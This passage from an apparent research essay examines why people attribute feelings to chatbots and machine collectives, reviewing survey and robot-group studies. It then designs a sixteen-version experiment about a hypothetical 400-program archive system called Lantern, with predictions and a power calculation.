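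After reading all 99 passages, 46% of the South Koreans chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale of how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness, and 9% chose the lowest. In the American survey of mid-2024, 43% chose the lowest point for ChatGPT. The two surveys differed in country, chatbot and scale, but reading what a chatbot writes may well explain part of the gap. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher for both planning and feeling after seeing three short prompts with its answers.

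This fits the AGENCY model, in which people must encounter a cue, not just read a description of one. The model can explain why ChatGPT scored no higher than a rock, because people saw only a picture of it and two sentences about it and had no conversation with it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found that people most reliably attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents that use language and respond to what someone has just said. But that finding is about thoughts, and it supports the model's explanation only if it also holds for feelings. The functional-role explanation would also predict higher ratings after a conversation, because a conversation shows people what a chatbot can do.

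The low average ratings in the chatbot surveys, 12 out of 100 for feelings, are what one would expect if people want a body before they attribute feelings. The strict embodiment explanation has trouble only with the minority who give clearly higher ratings and with the effect of what the chatbot writes. Some writers treat the surveys as showing that people readily see consciousness in things without bodies. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, for instance, describes the attributions to conversational AI as high, but the average for feelings hardly supports that.

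### One chatbot is not a collective

Lantern differs from ChatGPT in at least two ways that matter. Its copies work together and change one another's behaviour, so there is something for the group as a whole to do. And people can think of it either as one thing or as 400. (Many copies of ChatGPT also run at once, but they answer different users and don't form a team, and someone rating ChatGPT is unlikely to be picturing them.)

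The wording of a survey could matter more for a collective. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for their participants as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". Someone who thinks Lantern could be afraid might still say no under this definition, because 400 copies reading 400 different letters don't seem to have a single point of view. Using this definition would build part of the simplicity claim into the question.

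Whether people see one mind or many in a group of machines depends partly on how the machines present themselves. In *You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022), 166 people watched short animations of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk, and then described each individual they could interact with. Of the 1,112 responses, 586 mentioned one mind shared by several robots and 542 mentioned a separate mind for each, with some mentioning both. One participant wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units."

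A shared name and voice made one mind more likely, and so did speaking in unison and saying "we are". The researchers also asked how unified the group seemed, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100:

| How the robots introduced themselves | Mean unity |
|---|---|
| All speak together | 84 |
| Each speaks in turn | 69 |
| Only one speaks | 62 |

These numbers suggest that having a single speaker can make a group seem less like one mind. When only one robot spoke, some participants took it to be the supervisor or spokesperson of the other two. Those participants could see the silent robots, whereas an archivist using Lantern's single chat window can't see the copies. She may think of Lantern as one mind until she learns about the copies, and then start to think of the chat window as their spokesperson.

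If people see Lantern as one mind running in many places, the agents claim and the leftover claim may not apply to it, because its parts would not be separate minds. This possibility doesn't arise for companies, since nobody thinks the employees of Acme are one person.

Bejarano and colleagues didn't ask about feelings. Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017) came somewhat closer in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, which compared single robots, cohesive groups and diverse groups, with participants in the United States and Japan. People in both countries attributed more mind to diverse groups than to single robots, so being in a group doesn't always reduce the mind people see in machines. But mind includes more than feeling, and a participant who sees more mind in a diverse group may be thinking of the separate robots in it, because their differences make each one look like an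 individual.

Studies of robot swarms have examined the emotions people perceive in a swarm's movements. *Emotional Tandem Robots* (2024) reports that observers in earlier experiments correctly identified the emotion that a swarm of small robots expressed through its movements. They could do this without thinking that the swarm felt anything, just as people can hear that a tune is sad. *Towards Affective Drone Swarms* (2018) examined whether jagged flight paths affect the emotion viewers perceive in a swarm of drones, the emotion they feel themselves and how safe they feel. None of these measures shows whether viewers think the drones have feelings.

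Swarms are also hard to compare with one another. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) discusses three systems used in performances. The systems differed in how they moved, but also in size, shape, sound, coverings and staging. The paper acknowledges that one can't tell which of these differences affected the audience and calls for controlled comparisons.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people attribute feelings to a collective of programs as such. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may increasingly see AI systems as they see corporations, since people already credit both with more planning than feeling. They add that corporations differ from AI systems in being collective. Lantern is collective too, so it would be a good case to test.

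### Sixteen versions of Lantern

An experiment could vary four things about Lantern independently:

- **What the state does.** After the storage fault, either the warning makes every member stop and protect the finished work, or it goes into a log that nobody reads and the work continues.
- **Robot bodies.** Either each member handles the paper letters through a robot in the archive, or the members work from scanned images.
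- **Conversation.** Either Lantern answers the archivists as "I" through one chat window, or the transcripts simply appear in a folder.
- **Members.** Lantern consists of either 400 programs or 400 people working from home. In the versions with robots, the people steer them remotely.

Two options for each of the four make sixteen descriptions. Each participant would read one, then rate from 1 to 7 whether Lantern is afraid of losing the letters and whether it wants to keep them safe. The study needs the question about wanting because the explanations have to account for a gap between feelings and thoughts. If human members lowered both ratings equally, composition would matter but wouldn't explain why people single out feelings.

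Readers might take "Lantern is afraid" to mean that its human members are afraid, which would raise the ratings for people and hide the effect the leftover claim predicts. Every description should therefore say that no member is afraid, and the question should ask about Lantern itself. The chat window should show only discussion of letters, because Kang and colleagues' results suggest that emotional language alone would raise the ratings. The reply should combine suggestions from many members so readers don't attribute it to one employee.

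The table shows how each explanation expects the ratings of fear to change.

| Explanation | State guides action | Members have robot bodies | Lantern converses as one | Members are programs, not people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role | Higher | No change if readers infer the same function | Little change | No change if readers infer the same function |
| Embodiment | No change without a suitable body | Higher, if the robots count as one | No change | No change |
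| AGENCY model | No change | Slightly higher, if readers picture movement | Higher, mainly in fast answers | No change |
| Composition, agents claim | No change | No change | No change | Higher, if programs seem less like agents |
| Composition, leftover claim | No change | No change | No change | Higher, if readers think programs feel nothing |
| Composition, simplicity claim | No change | No change | Higher, if readers forget the parts | No change |

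The robots test the embodiment explanation only loosely, because they give Lantern 400 bodies rather than one. Robots aren't alive, so the living-body claim predicts that they won't help at all. Someone who holds the single-body claim could dismiss a null result by saying that Lantern still has no body of its own. Another version, in which the robots lock together into one large machine that moves around the archive, would test the single-body claim properly.

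The leftover claim could be tested more sharply within the same data by asking participants at the end whether they think the members can feel anything. Those who believe that programs have feelings should be about as reluctant to call a Lantern afraid when it is made of programs as when it is made of people. Only those who think programs feel nothing should be less reluctant when it is made of programs.

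More than one explanation may be right. If people require both a state that guides action and a body, the ratings should rise only when Lantern has both. Detecting this pattern would take a large sample. With 60 people per description, or 960 in total, each column of the table compares 480 people with another 480. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 points between the two groups. An interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another, would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

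The experiment also needs a check on what readers assume about function, or Phelan's complaint about earlier studies would apply to it as well. Readers may assume that members with robots can carry the letters out of danger, even if this isn't in the description.

Experiments provide direct evidence that descriptions of AI have such side effects. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people in which an AI was described as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI autonomous made it seem more sentient, and calling it sentient had a stronger effect on how autonomous it seemed.

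That asymmetry is another reason not to measure assumed function and correct for it afterwards, because participants who think Lantern is afraid may infer that it can protect itself. It would be better to check assumed function beforehand with different people, who would read the sixteen descriptions and rate how likely Lantern is to notice a threat, drop its other work, rescue the transcripts and avoid the faulty storage later. They would answer no questions about feelings. If the versions with robots scored higher, the experimenters could rewrite them, perhaps by saying that the robots are bolted to their desks, and repeat the check until the difference was negligible.
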